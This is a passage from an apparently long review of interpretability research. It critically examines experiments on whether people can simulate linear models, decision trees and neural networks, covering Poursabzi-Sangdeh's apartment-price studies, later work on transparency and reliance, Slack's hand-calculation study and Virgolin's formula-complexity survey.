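Surprisingly, people who could see all eight coefficients predicted the model's output less accurately than people who could see none. In Experiment 1, seeing the coefficients lowered the simulation error by $74,000 with two features but raised it by $22,000 with eight. In Experiment 2, it lowered the error by $8,000 with two features and raised it by $4,000 with eight.

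Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not registered a hypothesis about this. After their fourth experiment, they went back to the data and compared the clear eight-feature condition with the other three combined. Its error was higher in both Experiment 1 (t(994) = 7.96, p < 0.001) and Experiment 2 (t(594) = 7.23, p < 0.001). Choosing a comparison after seeing the results makes a false positive more likely, because one group will always have the highest error and it is natural to test that one.

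These t values also overstate the case against showing the coefficients. They compare the clear eight-feature condition with the other three conditions, including the clear two-feature model, which had by far the lowest error. The clear eight-feature condition would therefore have looked worse even if it had only matched the black boxes. The relevant comparison is with the black box that used the same eight features. In an early version of the paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues made this comparison for Experiment 1 and found t(996) = 3.00 and p = 0.002, but they warned that the comparison was not preregistered and that the result could be due to chance. The means and test statistics in the final version imply a gap of only about two standard errors in Experiment 1 and roughly three in Experiment 2.

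That is modest evidence that eight visible coefficients make people worse at prediction, though it is more convincing because the second experiment found an effect in the same direction with new participants. The evidence that seeing the coefficients helps less with eight features than with two is much stronger. In both experiments, the effect of seeing the coefficients depended significantly on the number of features (F = 41.48 and F = 43.14, p < 0.001). Even if the harm is due to chance, the large benefit that people got from seeing two coefficients disappeared with eight.

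People in the clear eight-feature condition had the same examples as people with the eight-feature black box and could have ignored the coefficients, so it is not obvious why the extra information would make them worse at simulating the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose information overload, meaning that the amount of detail on the screen draws attention away from what matters. They suggested this mainly to explain why people with clear models missed the model's mistakes, and they consider the simulation results consistent with it.

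Another possibility is that people tried to calculate the price and made mistakes. One slip in a long sum can produce a much larger error than guessing from examples, which usually gives a plausible price. For the apartment above, adding the maintenance fee term instead of subtracting it makes the answer about $200,000 too high, and doing the same with the total rooms adds $225,000. The two-feature model has only one number to subtract, and the instructions drew attention to it. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations, because the researchers did not record how participants made their guesses.

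### What people can do and what they will do

In Lipton's sense, anyone with a calculator can simulate a linear model with eight visible coefficients, while nobody can simulate a black box, so it would be odd to conclude that the linear model is less simulatable. The experiments tested whether participants could predict the model's output, and the researchers accepted both calculations and guesses.

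Participants had little reason to calculate, because they were paid $2.50 however accurate their predictions were. If each step takes ten seconds, working out all twelve test apartments takes eight minutes with the two-feature model and 32 minutes with the eight-feature model. Participants had an hour for the whole session, so the longer calculation was possible, but few people will do half an hour of arithmetic for that amount when they can enter any answer on a slider. Part of the difference between the two clear conditions may therefore reflect how many people did the arithmetic.

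A person who glances at a price estimate on a property website is in much the same position as the participants, and the results suggest that showing eight coefficients does little to help such a person predict the output. But a defence attorney who is checking a client's risk score has a strong motive to finish the sum, and the experiments provide little evidence about whether she would get it right.

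### How much the comparison says about size

Every condition had the same apartments and outputs, so the differences in simulation error must come from how the researchers presented the model. But the two presentations differed in more than the number of terms. Both coefficients in the smaller model are positive, which is easy to believe because more bathrooms and more space should cost more. Three of the six extra coefficients in the larger model are negative. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention that the coefficient for total rooms is negative because the number of rooms is correlated with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. They suggest that participants may have found this coefficient confusing or thought it was a mistake. They were concerned that these participants would follow the model less, but someone who doesn't believe that an extra room lowers the price may also guess too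 high when predicting the model's output.

The distance from the subway could cause the same trouble. The model adds $100,000 for each mile, but many buyers would expect to pay more to live near a station. The extra features also require more awkward arithmetic, such as multiplying by 0.178. An eight-feature model with round, positive and unsurprising coefficients might have been much easier to predict. Without such a condition, we can't tell how much of the added error comes from the number of features.

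In *Comparables XAI* (2026), participants estimated house prices, salaries or energy consumption with the help of various explanations, and some of the less technical ones struggled to understand the factors of a linear regression. One participant objected that the model gave too much weight to education, because no employer checks for a degree after someone has worked for 25 years. This is only indirect evidence about simulation, because participants were estimating the true value and not the model's output. It does suggest that the results might be different for people who work with regressions, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list their reliance on laypeople among the limitations of their experiments.

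Showing everyone all eight feature values probably made the two-feature model harder to predict than it would be in practice. Participants with that model had to pick out the relevant values and ignore the rest, and some may have adjusted their guesses for a third bedroom, which the model ignored. *Incremental XAI* (2024), which also concerned house prices, showed participants only selected attributes and told them that the others were less important to the price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues wonder whether telling participants that the other six features would not improve the model's accuracy would have changed how they saw the two-feature model.

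The matching procedure probably also made the eight-feature model look easier to simulate than it is. On the ten apartments included in the simulation results, participants could ignore the six extra features without increasing their error. But on the eleventh test apartment, which the researchers left out of those results, the extra terms lower the output by about $90,000, and the two models give different rounded prices. If the researchers had used many apartments like that one, participants who ignored the extra features would have had larger errors.

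The experiments compared only models with two features and models with eight. The results are compatible with Honegger's proposed limit of two variables for a linear regression, but they would look the same if people coped well with five features and began to struggle at six. Eight features is also not many. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), an experiment on Dutch house prices, used ten, and its designers kept all of them because they expected many real applications with tabular data to have a similar number or more.

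## Apartment prices: following the model and catching its mistakes

In the same experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people who can predict a model's output also use the model better, following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. They used the selling-price estimates that participants gave after seeing the model's output.

### Following the model on ordinary apartments

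The deviation is the absolute difference between the model's output $m$ and the participant's own estimate $u_a$ of the selling price:

$$|m-u_a|$$

A small deviation means that the participant stayed close to the model. The researchers' registered hypothesis was that, on the ten ordinary test apartments, people with the clear two-feature model would deviate less than people with the eight-feature black box. The means in Experiment 1 were:

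| Condition | Deviation from the model (dollars) | Error against the selling price (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | 155,000 | 233,000 |
| Clear, eight features | 164,000 | 248,000 |
| Black box, two features | 144,000 | 232,000 |
| Black box, eight features | 151,000 | 234,000 |
| No model | | 331,000 |

The results did not support the hypothesis. The clear two-feature group deviated by $4,000 more than the eight-feature black-box group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5). There was also no significant difference in Experiment 2, where prices were a tenth as high (t(594) = 0.49, p = 0.63). The figures for Experiment 1 imply a standard error of about $6,000, so the researchers are unlikely to have missed a benefit of more than about $10,000.

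Participants would have estimated prices more accurately if they had followed the model more closely. Its rounded outputs missed the selling prices of these ten apartments by about $170,000 on average, so every group could have cut its error by more than a quarter by copying the output each time. The model did help participants somewhat, since people without one were off by $331,000. But participants also adjusted its outputs, and on average the adjustments made their estimates worse.

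In Experiment 1, people with the clear two-feature model reported a quarter of a point more confidence in their model, on a five-point scale, than people with the eight-feature black box. They did not act on that confidence, and the difference in confidence was not significant in Experiment 2.

If anything, seeing the coefficients made people follow the model slightly less. Across both model sizes in Experiment 1, participants in the clear conditions deviated from the model's predictions by about $12,000 more than those in the black-box conditions (F(1, 994) = 5.83, p = 0.016). The difference in Experiment 2 was in the same direction but could be due to chance (p = 0.07). In an analysis the researchers had not preregistered, the clear eight-feature group followed the model least in both experiments. That group had also been the worst at predicting what the model would say.

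Being able to predict a model doesn't necessarily give people a reason to follow it more. A participant who knows that the model uses only bathrooms and floor area may reasonably decide that it is missing something, especially when the screen shows the values of six other features. Psychologists call this the broken leg problem, after the example of a model that predicts very well whether people will go to the cinema in a given week, but should be ignored for someone known to be in a leg cast. Using the other six features barely improves accuracy, but participants had no way of knowing that.

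### One bedroom and three bathrooms

The two odd apartments at the end of the test are both based on the model's bathroom coefficient, which adds $350,000 per bathroom however small the apartment is.

Apartment 11 is a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The two-feature model predicts a price of $1,190,000, but the apartment sold for $649,000.

Apartment 12 is invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature model's output in dollars is

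$$3\times 350{,}000 + 726\times 1{,}000 - 260{,}000 = 1{,}516{,}000$$

The eight-feature model predicts $1,475,960, so everyone with a model saw a price of $1.5 million. The apartment is invented, so there is no selling price to compare this with, but the two-feature model predicts only $816,000 for the same floor area with one bathroom. Given what apartment 11 sold for, $1.5 million is almost certainly far too high.

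The researchers suspected that people shown the coefficients would be better at correcting this mistake, because they could see that the bathrooms alone contributed more than a million dollars. But the researchers also recognized that people who understand a model may follow it more closely, so for Experiment 1 they registered only the hypothesis that the conditions would differ.

Participants in the clear conditions, who saw the model's coefficients, stayed closer to its inflated price for apartment 12 than participants in the black-box conditions did (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003). The researchers had expected the opposite. The average estimates were $1.48 million and $1.38 million in the two clear conditions, and $1.36 million and $1.25 million in the two black-box conditions. Before Experiment 2, the researchers preregistered this result as their prediction, and the new participants' estimates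 confirmed it (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001).

For apartment 11, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared people's estimates with the real selling price. In both experiments, estimates in the clear conditions were further from that price than those in the black-box conditions (p < 0.001 and p = 0.008), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they deviated from the model. Absolute deviation is a poor measure of whether people catch a mistake, because it is the same for an estimate $200,000 above the model's output as for one $200,000 below it, and only the lower estimate is a correction.

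The black-box groups did not do well either. On apartment 11, people with any of the models made larger errors than people with none, the reverse of what happened on ordinary apartments. On apartment 12, the black-box groups corrected more of the mistake, but probably not most of it, since an average of $1.25 million is still more than $400,000 above what the two-feature model would predict for the same apartment with one bathroom.

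### Measuring how far people move towards a model

A small deviation can arise in two ways. A participant may have changed her mind after seeing the model's output, or she may have had a similar price in mind all along. Experiment 3 separated these cases with a measure from research on advice. If $u_1$ is the participant's estimate before seeing the model's output $m$, and $u_2$ is her estimate afterwards, then

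$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Suppose the model's output is $1.2 million. A participant who first says $800,000 and then $1.1 million has moved $300,000 of the $400,000 towards the model, so her weight of advice is 0.75. Another participant who says $1.1 million both times has a weight of 0. Both final estimates deviate from the model's output by $100,000. Weight of advice is undefined when the first estimate already equals the model's output, so the researchers left those cases out. It also ignores direction, so a participant who went from $800,000 down to $500,000 would also score 0.75.

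The researchers recruited 1,000 new participants and analysed data from 999. People in the pilot seemed to have applied the model's coefficients from memory, so the researchers now collected first estimates for all twelve apartments before mentioning a model. Participants then saw each apartment again, along with the model's output and their own earlier estimate, and gave a final estimate. They never had to guess the model's output. A fifth group saw the eight-feature black box labelled "Human Expert" instead of "Model".

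The average weight of advice was 0.64 in both clear conditions, 0.55 for the two-feature black box, 0.60 for the eight-feature black box and 0.61 for the supposed expert. The registered comparison, between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box, again showed no significant difference (t(819) = 1.27, p = 0.2).

Comparing both clear conditions with both black-box conditions gives a different result. People seem to have given the model somewhat more weight when they could see its coefficients (F = 10.47, p = 0.001, reported in an appendix to the paper). The researchers had not preregistered this comparison, and the effect is in the opposite direction from the deviations in Experiment 1. Since the effects are small and their direction changes with the procedure, there is little reason to expect that showing people a model's coefficients will reliably make them follow it.

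The results for the unusual apartments also changed. People in the clear conditions were not significantly worse at correcting the model than people in the black-box conditions on either apartment 11 (p = 0.34) or apartment 12 (p = 0.85).

### Overload and anchoring

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two conjectures about why seeing the coefficients did harm in Experiments 1 and 2 but not in Experiment 3.

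One possible explanation is information overload, which might also explain the poor predictions with eight coefficients. Here the researchers mean that people with coefficients on the screen would fail to notice that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms, not that their working memory would be strained. In Experiment 3, participants first considered each apartment without any model in view, so they had a chance to notice its odd layout.

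The other possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they can see. In Experiments 1 and 2, a participant's guess at the model's output stayed on the screen while she made her own estimate. Someone who had correctly predicted $1.5 million for apartment 12 therefore saw two high numbers, her guess and the model's output. People with a black box guessed lower, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they had a lower anchor. In Experiment 3, the number on the screen was the participant's own earlier estimate. If anchoring is the explanation, simulating the model well contributed to people's errors, because those who best predicted the model's mistake had the most misleading anchor.

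Experiment 4 had 800 new participants and used only the two-feature model, either clear or as a black box. The researchers dropped the simulation task, so nobody had a guess of their own to anchor on. For half the participants, they added a message in red to the unusual apartments, pointing out the strange combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking people to take it into account. They used the apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet again, and invented a still stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the model prices at $1,140,000. The average estimates, in millions of dollars, were:

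| Condition | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, no warning | 1.43 | 1.03 |
| Black box, no warning | 1.32 | 0.92 |
| Clear, warning | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Black box, warning | 1.27 | 0.84 |

Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again corrected less of the mistake on both apartments than people who didn't (p < 0.001). Nobody in this experiment guessed the model's output, so anchoring on such a guess can't be the whole explanation. With the warning, the gap disappeared for the 726-square-foot apartment. About half of it remained for the smaller apartment, though that could be due to chance (p = 0.1).

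This result is consistent with the coefficients having distracted people from the number of bathrooms, but it doesn't prove it, because a warning would also help people who had noticed the bathrooms but thought the coefficient was a good enough reason for the high price. The clear two-feature display adds only a few numbers to the screen, which seems unlikely to overload people. If the amount of detail were the cause, eight coefficients should have hidden the mistake better than two, but the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features on how well people corrected it.

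Experiment 4 also removed the possible anchor from every condition instead of comparing people with and without one. Anchoring may therefore have added to the harm in the first two experiments, but these data can't determine by how much.

### Using the coefficients to find mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues do not conclude that designers should give up on simple, clear models, partly because such a model helped them design their own experiments. Knowing its coefficients let them invent apartments that it would overprice. Each bathroom adds $350,000 whatever the floor area, so a small apartment with several bathrooms gets an absurdly high price. The model prices a 350-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms at about $3,260 per square foot, compared with $1,110 for an ordinary 788-square-foot apartment with one bathroom that they also used. With a black box, they would have had to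 find such cases by trying out inputs.

So the coefficients helped the researchers find the mistake but made participants less likely to correct it. The researchers were trying to make the model fail and had as long as they liked, while participants valued one apartment after another, most with no hint that anything was wrong. An auditor who has to approve a model is in the researchers' position, and a clerk who handles cases one at a time is in the participants'. But no condition asked participants to look for inputs on which the model would fail, so the experiments don't show how many people could find them.

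The researchers give other reasons too. Policymakers may insist on seeing inside a model that courts use, to check that it does not rely on race or stand-ins for race. People may also be more willing to adopt a simple model. In Experiment 1, average errors on ordinary apartments differed by at most $16,000 between the four ways of presenting the model, and all were far below the error of people without a model. Wider adoption could therefore improve decisions even if the presentation itself does not.

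They also suggest that software could flag unusual inputs automatically, ask people for their own estimate before showing the model's, or hide the coefficients until someone asks for them. Experiment 3 gives some support to asking for an estimate first, since the harm from seeing the coefficients did not appear there. Experiment 4 supports warnings, but its designers already knew which apartments were unusual. An automatic system would have to detect them and would sometimes miss one.

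### Later tests of transparency and reliance

Researchers have since tested whether transparency changes how much people rely on a model, using other tasks and kinds of explanation. None of the experiments below directly replicates the apartment study.

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) had 1,511 people predict whether couples who had met at speed-dating events would want a second date. Participants made their own predictions, then saw an AI system's prediction and could revise theirs. Some also saw which variables mattered most to the system, either in general or for that couple, and some learned the outcome after each couple. The explanations produced no robust increase in the weight of advice. Learning the outcomes did increase it, but improved accuracy only modestly, partly because it also led people to overshoot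 the system's prediction or move away from it. People can't work out a model's output just from knowing which variables are important, so the study tested explanations rather than a model that people could simulate.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, used a generalized additive model (GAM), which replaces the straight lines of a linear model with curves, one for each feature. A person can work out the output by reading one value off each curve and adding them up. The model predicted hourly bicycle rentals from six features, such as temperature and time of day.

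Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm's predictions, even when those are better than their own. In 2018, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output. Bohlen and colleagues repeated that experiment with bicycle rentals and showed about half of their 280 participants the model's curves. Unlike the participants in the apartment experiments, these people could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. Before making 20 predictions, 180 of them had to decide whether to use the model. If they chose it, some had to accept its output unchanged, and others could adjust it by up to 50 bicycles.

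The option to adjust raised the share who chose the model from 51.1 to 73.9 percent (p = 0.003). Of those who saw the curves, 63.9 percent chose the model, compared with 60.2 percent of those who did not (p = 0.72). Because so few people made the choice, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 18. Participants who saw the curves also made slightly smaller errors, averaging 109 bicycles rather than 116, but this too could be chance (p = 0.09). Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect such a small effect reliably.

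They also point out that participants saw the curves before learning that they would have to choose, and that nobody measured whether participants studied the curves. The experiment is good evidence that control over the output makes people more willing to use a model, but much weaker evidence that transparency has no such effect.

Of the 280 participants, 68 made more accurate predictions than the model, and 67 of those had access to its outputs. Bohlen and colleagues therefore judged performance by error rather than by deviation from the model's predictions, which would have counted useful corrections as aversion to the model.

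In some experiments, an explanation has made people rely on an algorithm less. Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, asked students to choose which spare parts to stock under a weight limit. The students got advice from a simple rule that kept adding the part with the most value for its weight until the limit was reached. The rule gave the best possible answer in these cases, yet students who had it explained to them followed the advice less often than those who did not. In a second experiment, participants forecast demand for products and all received the same advice. Explaining a simple algorithm lowered the weight they gave to the advice, while explaining a complex one raised it.

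The journal version, *The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022), attributes the effect to whether people consider the algorithm's complexity appropriate to the task, rather than to the algorithm itself. Simulatable models are still at risk, since people are more likely to dismiss an algorithm as too simple when they can see all of it.

Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024) found a similar drop in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*. Their 609 participants ran an imaginary bread shop and ordered loaves each day before knowing the demand. Participants followed a black box's recommendations in 45.2 percent of rounds. The figure was 39.9 percent for those who also saw the algorithm's steps as a decision tree, and 35.7 percent for those who saw both the steps and the reasons behind the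 design. Only the drop from 45.2 to 35.7 percent is significant at the usual threshold. The algorithm earned more than all but 52 of the participants, so ignoring it was usually a mistake. Altintas and colleagues suspect that people who saw how the algorithm calculated its orders came to believe they could calculate better ones.

People sometimes trust a model more when it looks simple. Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman (2024), in *What do we even know about interpretability?*, presented the same model either as logical rules or as a score that people add up. Participants relied more on the score, and made more serious errors with it. When the researchers replaced the score's whole-number points with non-integer coefficients, people behaved much as they did with the rules. The version that looked easier got more trust than it deserved, which is closer to the result for the three-bathroom apartment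 than to the result for the spare parts.

Telling people only which features a model uses may be more useful than fuller transparency. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (2025), participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help and sometimes had information that the algorithm lacked. They tended to average their own estimate with the algorithm's whether or not they had such information, which raised their error by 20 to 61 percent. Telling them which features the algorithm used, while leaving it a black box, cut their error by 25 percent, because they could better judge when and how to depart from it. In the apartment experiments, even the black-box groups knew which features the model used, so the difference between the clear and black-box conditions shows only the effect of adding the coefficients, not the effect of transparency as a whole.

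## Working out outputs by hand: trees, logistic regressions, neural networks and formulas

In a 2019 study, Slack and colleagues gave people flow charts and worksheets and asked them to calculate a model's output by hand. The study is the closest experimental test of Lipton's wording, because participants in the apartment-price experiments could guess the output without doing any arithmetic. Slack and colleagues wanted to check the common belief that people can simulate decision trees and logistic regressions but not neural networks.

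### Flow charts and worksheets

The researchers recruited 1,000 people with at least a high-school education through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and paid each $3.50. Everyone worked with one model of each type, in random order. For each model, participants first did a simulation task, working out whether the output for a given input was yes or no. They then did a "what if" task on the same input with one feature slightly changed.

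Slack and colleagues trained the models on artificial data. They generated points with two, four or eight features and labelled each point yes or no according to which side of a straight boundary it fell on. In one of the two datasets with two features, the boundary depended on a single feature, so a tree could classify each point with one comparison. In the other three datasets, the boundary was slanted. A logistic regression can fit a slanted boundary exactly, but a tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so it has to approximate the slope with a staircase of many comparisons. These three datasets therefore suited logistic regression better than trees. Every model classified at least 99 percent of the test points correctly.

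Participants saw each tree as a flow chart. For a logistic regression, they got a worksheet with one line per feature. On each line, they multiplied the feature's value by its coefficient and wrote the product in a box. They then added up the boxes and the constant, put the sum into the logistic formula (the worksheet rounded $e$ to 2.7) and typed the formula into Google's search bar. They marked yes if the result was at least 0.5.

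The network worksheet repeated this procedure for each neuron, with one page per layer, and carried the results of each page over to the next. Slack and colleagues describe the network as having one hidden layer of three neurons, but their sample worksheet has two such layers. Its inputs are $a=-85$ and $b=-17$. The first neuron multiplies $a$ by −2.42 and $b$ by 0, then adds 0.84, which gives 206.54. Hidden neurons pass on a positive total unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The completed worksheet looks like this:

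| Neuron | Total | Value passed on |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, f | 206.54 | 206.54 |
| First layer, g | 16.42 | 16.42 |
| First layer, h | −112.91 | 0 |
| Second layer, j | −0.83 | 0 |
| Second layer, k | −221.19 | 0 |
| Second layer, l | −85.06 | 0 |
| Output | −4.78 | about 0.009, so the answer is no |

Working out the neural network's output by hand takes 18 multiplications, 18 additions and six comparisons with zero, plus the final formula. A logistic regression with the same two features takes two multiplications and two additions before that formula. Slack and colleagues planned to include models with ten features, but dropped them after seeing how long people took in pilot studies.

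### Counting a model's operations

Tests on people are expensive, so Slack and colleagues proposed a measure that developers could compute from the model alone. This measure, the operation count, is the number of arithmetic and logical steps a model performs on one input. To compute it, they rewrote the models' prediction code in plain Python and ran it with a tracer that counted every operation.

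For a tree, the count depends on the path. At each branching point the program looks up a value, which counts as an arithmetic operation, checks whether it has reached an endpoint, and compares the value with the threshold. There are two more operations at the end of the path. An input that passes through $d$ branching points therefore takes

$$3d+2$$

operations. In the researchers' example tree, the input $a=-80$, $b=200$ passes five branching points and takes 17 operations, of which 6 are arithmetic and 11 logical. The input $a=-64$, $b=115$ passes ten and takes 32, of which 11 are arithmetic and 21 logical. Slack and colleagues expected people to be slower and less accurate on the second input, though both belong to the same tree.

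A person with the flow chart makes only five comparisons for one input and ten for the other, so the operation count describes the program's work more closely than the person's. The difference hardly matters when comparing two paths through a tree, because both kinds of work grow together, but it matters more when comparing a tree with a logistic regression, because a comparison and a multiplication count equally, as if they were equally hard.

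### Better than chance on every model, but often wrong

Slack and colleagues analysed the answers of 930 participants who passed a simple addition question and said they had answered to the best of their ability. Judging by emails the researchers received, many of those who said they had not done their best had worked hard but doubted their answers. Excluding these people may have made the models look slightly easier to work through.

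| | Simulation correct | "What if" correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Because the researchers had balanced the inputs, guessing would give 50 percent on either task and 25 percent on both. (A fault in the survey lost the data for two of the eight inputs to one tree, so the balance was not quite perfect there.)

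The paper counts a model as locally interpretable if people can do both tasks, and concludes that trees and logistic regressions qualify but neural networks do not. On the simulation task alone, however, people did better than chance with the networks, giving 556 correct answers, about six standard errors above the 465 expected from guessing. By Lipton's definition, which concerns only the calculation, the networks therefore pass too, though by a smaller margin than the logistic regressions.

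The researchers also found no significant difference between networks and logistic regressions on the simulation task. They multiplied each p-value by 28, the number of statistical tests they considered, to allow for the larger chance of a false positive. The corrected p-value for this comparison was 1.3, which is above one only because of the multiplication. The uncorrected value would have been about 0.046, so there could still be a small difference. The test also treated the answers for each model as coming from different people, although the same 930 people worked with all three models. A paired test might have been more sensitive.

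Participants did poorly on the logistic regressions, considering that the worksheet spelled out every step. If each participant either worked out the answer or tossed a coin, and 64 percent were right, then only about 27 percent worked it out. The same calculation gives 54 percent for trees and 20 percent for networks. These estimates may be too high for the worksheets, because someone who makes a multiplication error can still end up on the correct side of 0.5.

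The number of steps explains little of this. With two features, a network like the one in the sample worksheet takes 42 steps before the final formula, and a logistic regression takes four. If errors came mainly from slips that accumulate with each step, participants' accuracy should have been much more than four percentage points lower on the networks than on the regressions. Perhaps many participants had trouble with something both worksheets required, such as multiplying negative numbers or typing in the last formula. Trees required neither, and people did best on them even though most of the data required deep trees.

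The number of steps matters more for how long the work takes. Slack and colleagues expected the whole session, with all three models, to take most people 20 to 30 minutes, and the average pay of $6.37 an hour implies that it took about 33 minutes on average. At ten seconds a step, the 42 steps in the sample network would take seven minutes. Lipton asks that the work take a reasonable time. Seven minutes might be reasonable for a court case but not for a clerk with a queue of applicants.

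### Why networks did worst on the "what if" task

For a tree, the "what if" task was a second simulation task, because participants still had the flow chart and could follow the path for the changed input. Their accuracy was almost the same on both tasks. With the other two models, participants saw their earlier calculations but got no new blanks to fill in. In a shorter workshop paper, Slack and colleagues describe judging the effect of a change without rerunning the model as the more complex task.

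It is much easier in a logistic regression than in a network. If feature $j$ changes by $\Delta$ and its coefficient is $\beta_j$, the new total is

$$z' = z+\beta_j\Delta$$

however many features the model has. With a coefficient of 0.5, for example, raising the feature by 10 adds 5 to the total. A participant who sees this needs one multiplication and one addition. In a network, the changed feature enters every neuron of the first layer, so almost every later number may change. That would explain why accuracy hardly fell for logistic regressions but dropped by six percentage points for networks. A mistake in the earlier calculation could also carry over, because participants were looking at their own answers.

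On this task, people did not do significantly better than chance with the neural networks (corrected p = 0.78, 95 percent confidence interval 49 to 59 percent). But dividing the p-value by 28 to undo the correction gives about 0.028, so a researcher who had planned only this one test would have reported that people did slightly better than chance. The result is therefore better evidence that the task was very hard than that nobody could do it.

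### Accuracy and the operation count

Slack and colleagues registered two main hypotheses in advance, that people would take longer and that they would be less accurate as the operation count rose. The timing results supported the first hypothesis for simulation. People also took longer on the "what if" task when the simulation had required more operations, most clearly with trees.

Accuracy fell clearly as the operation count rose for trees, but there was no clear trend for logistic regressions or networks. The researchers suggest that the range of counts may have been too small, which is likely given the design. The count varies between paths in a tree, but it is the same for every input to a given logistic regression or network. The four datasets had only three different numbers of features, so there were very few distinct counts to compare within either of these two types. Every network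 also needed more operations than any logistic regression, so comparing the two types cannot separate the effect of the count from the effect of the model type.

The abstract's statement that accuracy decreases as operations increase is therefore well supported only for paths through trees. Slack and colleagues hoped others could use the operation count to assess new types of model without a user study, but their data give little reason to trust it for comparing types. The display further complicates such comparisons, because a flow chart differs from a stack of worksheets in much more than the number of operations. They describe their results as applying to the models together with the way they presented them.

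Other studies have found trees easy to use. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) is about models that learn from rewards which actions to choose, such as moves in a game. Participants used such a model to help with five prompts, and finished faster with a tree or a list of rules than with a simplified neural network (p < 0.0001 for both). When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have abandoned the task.

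The best format for an explanation can depend on the reader's background. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 participants predicted what a model would do from explanations given as a tree, a program or text. Predictions were more accurate with trees overall, but participants with little computer science experience did better with a modified text explanation than with the tree (p < 0.001).

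### From operations to running time

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, extended the idea of measuring simulatability without people to about 40,000 small models. These included trees, linear models and neural networks, all trained to imitate larger networks on simple control problems, simulated robots and Atari games. Following Lipton's two subtypes, the researchers used the time a model takes to choose one action as a proxy for the work of working out a single prediction, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the work of reading the whole model.

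When Kohler and colleagues timed models in ordinary software, models of the same type took almost the same time even if one had many more parameters, because such software runs many operations at once. They therefore rewrote each model as a Python program with every operation written out, and ran the programs one operation at a time on the same kind of processor. Trees were then more interpretable than networks when measured by running time, but a network could be more interpretable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by program size.

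Kohler and colleagues consider the method valid because its conclusions resemble those of earlier user studies, which found trees easier to understand than equations, and because it reflects Lipton's point that a compact network may be easier to interpret than a deep tree. This is a weak check, because when two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders, it is easier to find one that agrees with any given expectation. No one in the study simulated a model by hand, and a processor's running time leaves out most of what makes multiplying numbers harder for a person than comparing them.

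### Which operations make a formula hard

Researchers need answers from people to give each kind of operation its own weight. Marco Virgolin and three colleagues collected such answers in 2020 for *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*. They worked on symbolic regression, which searches for a mathematical formula that fits a dataset. These searches usually keep formulas readable by keeping them short, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still treats short expressions as a route to simulatability. But *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) points out that an equation's size does not always reflect its complexity, because size doesn't account for what the symbols mean.

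Virgolin's team generated 1,000 random formulas from up to four variables, whole numbers from 0 to 10, multiples of π, and the operations of addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. They sent an online survey to students and staff at their institutions and shared it on Twitter and in a Reddit forum for casual mathematics. In about 35 days they received 334 responses. Each respondent answered eight questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4, which gave 2,672 answers in all.

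Four of the eight questions were simulation tasks. Respondents either matched a formula with its graph or picked the value closest to its output. In one sample question, the formula is

$$\frac{5x_1+1}{\cos(x_2-3.14)}$$

with $x_1=8$ and $x_2=6.28$, and the options are −410, −41, 410 and −20.5. The top is 41. The bottom is the cosine of 3.14, which is almost exactly −1, so the answer is −41. Someone who remembers that cosine needs no calculator. Someone who remembers only that a cosine is never larger than 1 in size can at least rule out −20.5.

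The researchers used the other four questions, which were about a formula's properties, to measure decomposability. One sample question is how $5\sin^{0.5}(x-3.14)$ behaves as $x$ goes from −1 to 1. When $x$ is positive, the sine is negative and has no real square root, so the correct answer is that the function is bounded but not always defined. Every question had four options, so a guesser would be right 25 percent of the time.

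The researchers then described each formula by four numbers:

- $\ell$, its length, counting every variable, constant and operation
- $n_o$, the number of operations
- $n_{nao}$, the number of operations other than addition, subtraction, multiplication and division
- $n_{naoc}$, the length of the longest chain of such non-arithmetic operations applied one to another, as in the sine of a square root.

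They grouped answers about formulas that shared all four numbers and dropped groups with fewer than ten answers, which left 73 data points. For each group they multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If 80 percent of the answers were correct and the average confidence was 0.75, the score was 60 percent. To predict this score they fitted a linear model with an elastic net, which combines the lasso's penalty with a penalty on squared coefficients. The result was

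$$79.1-0.2\,\ell-0.5\,n_o-3.4\,n_{nao}-4.5\,n_{naoc}$$

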